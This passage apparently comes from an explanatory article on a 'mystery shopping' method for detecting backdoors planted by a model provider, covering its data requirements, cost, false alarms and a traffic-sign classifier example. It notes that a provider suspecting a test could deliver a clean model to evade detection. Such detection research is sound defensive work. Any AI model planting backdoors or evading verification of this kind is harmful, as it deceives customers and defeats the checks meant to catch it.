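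The method depends on knowing the training data and recipe, so Berta and colleagues consider it unsuitable for services based on a provider's private data. A provider that saves money by training for fewer rounds than agreed could also cause a false alarm. Training the reference models takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training a single model, although the authority can reuse them as long as the task stays secret.

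The firm in the traffic-sign example therefore can't use mystery shopping on the classifier it received. It could order a second classifier from the same provider, using public photographs of traffic signs. A pass would be evidence that the provider didn't plant a backdoor in the second classifier. It would also be evidence about the first if the provider treats all its customers alike, but a provider that suspects a test can deliver a clean model.
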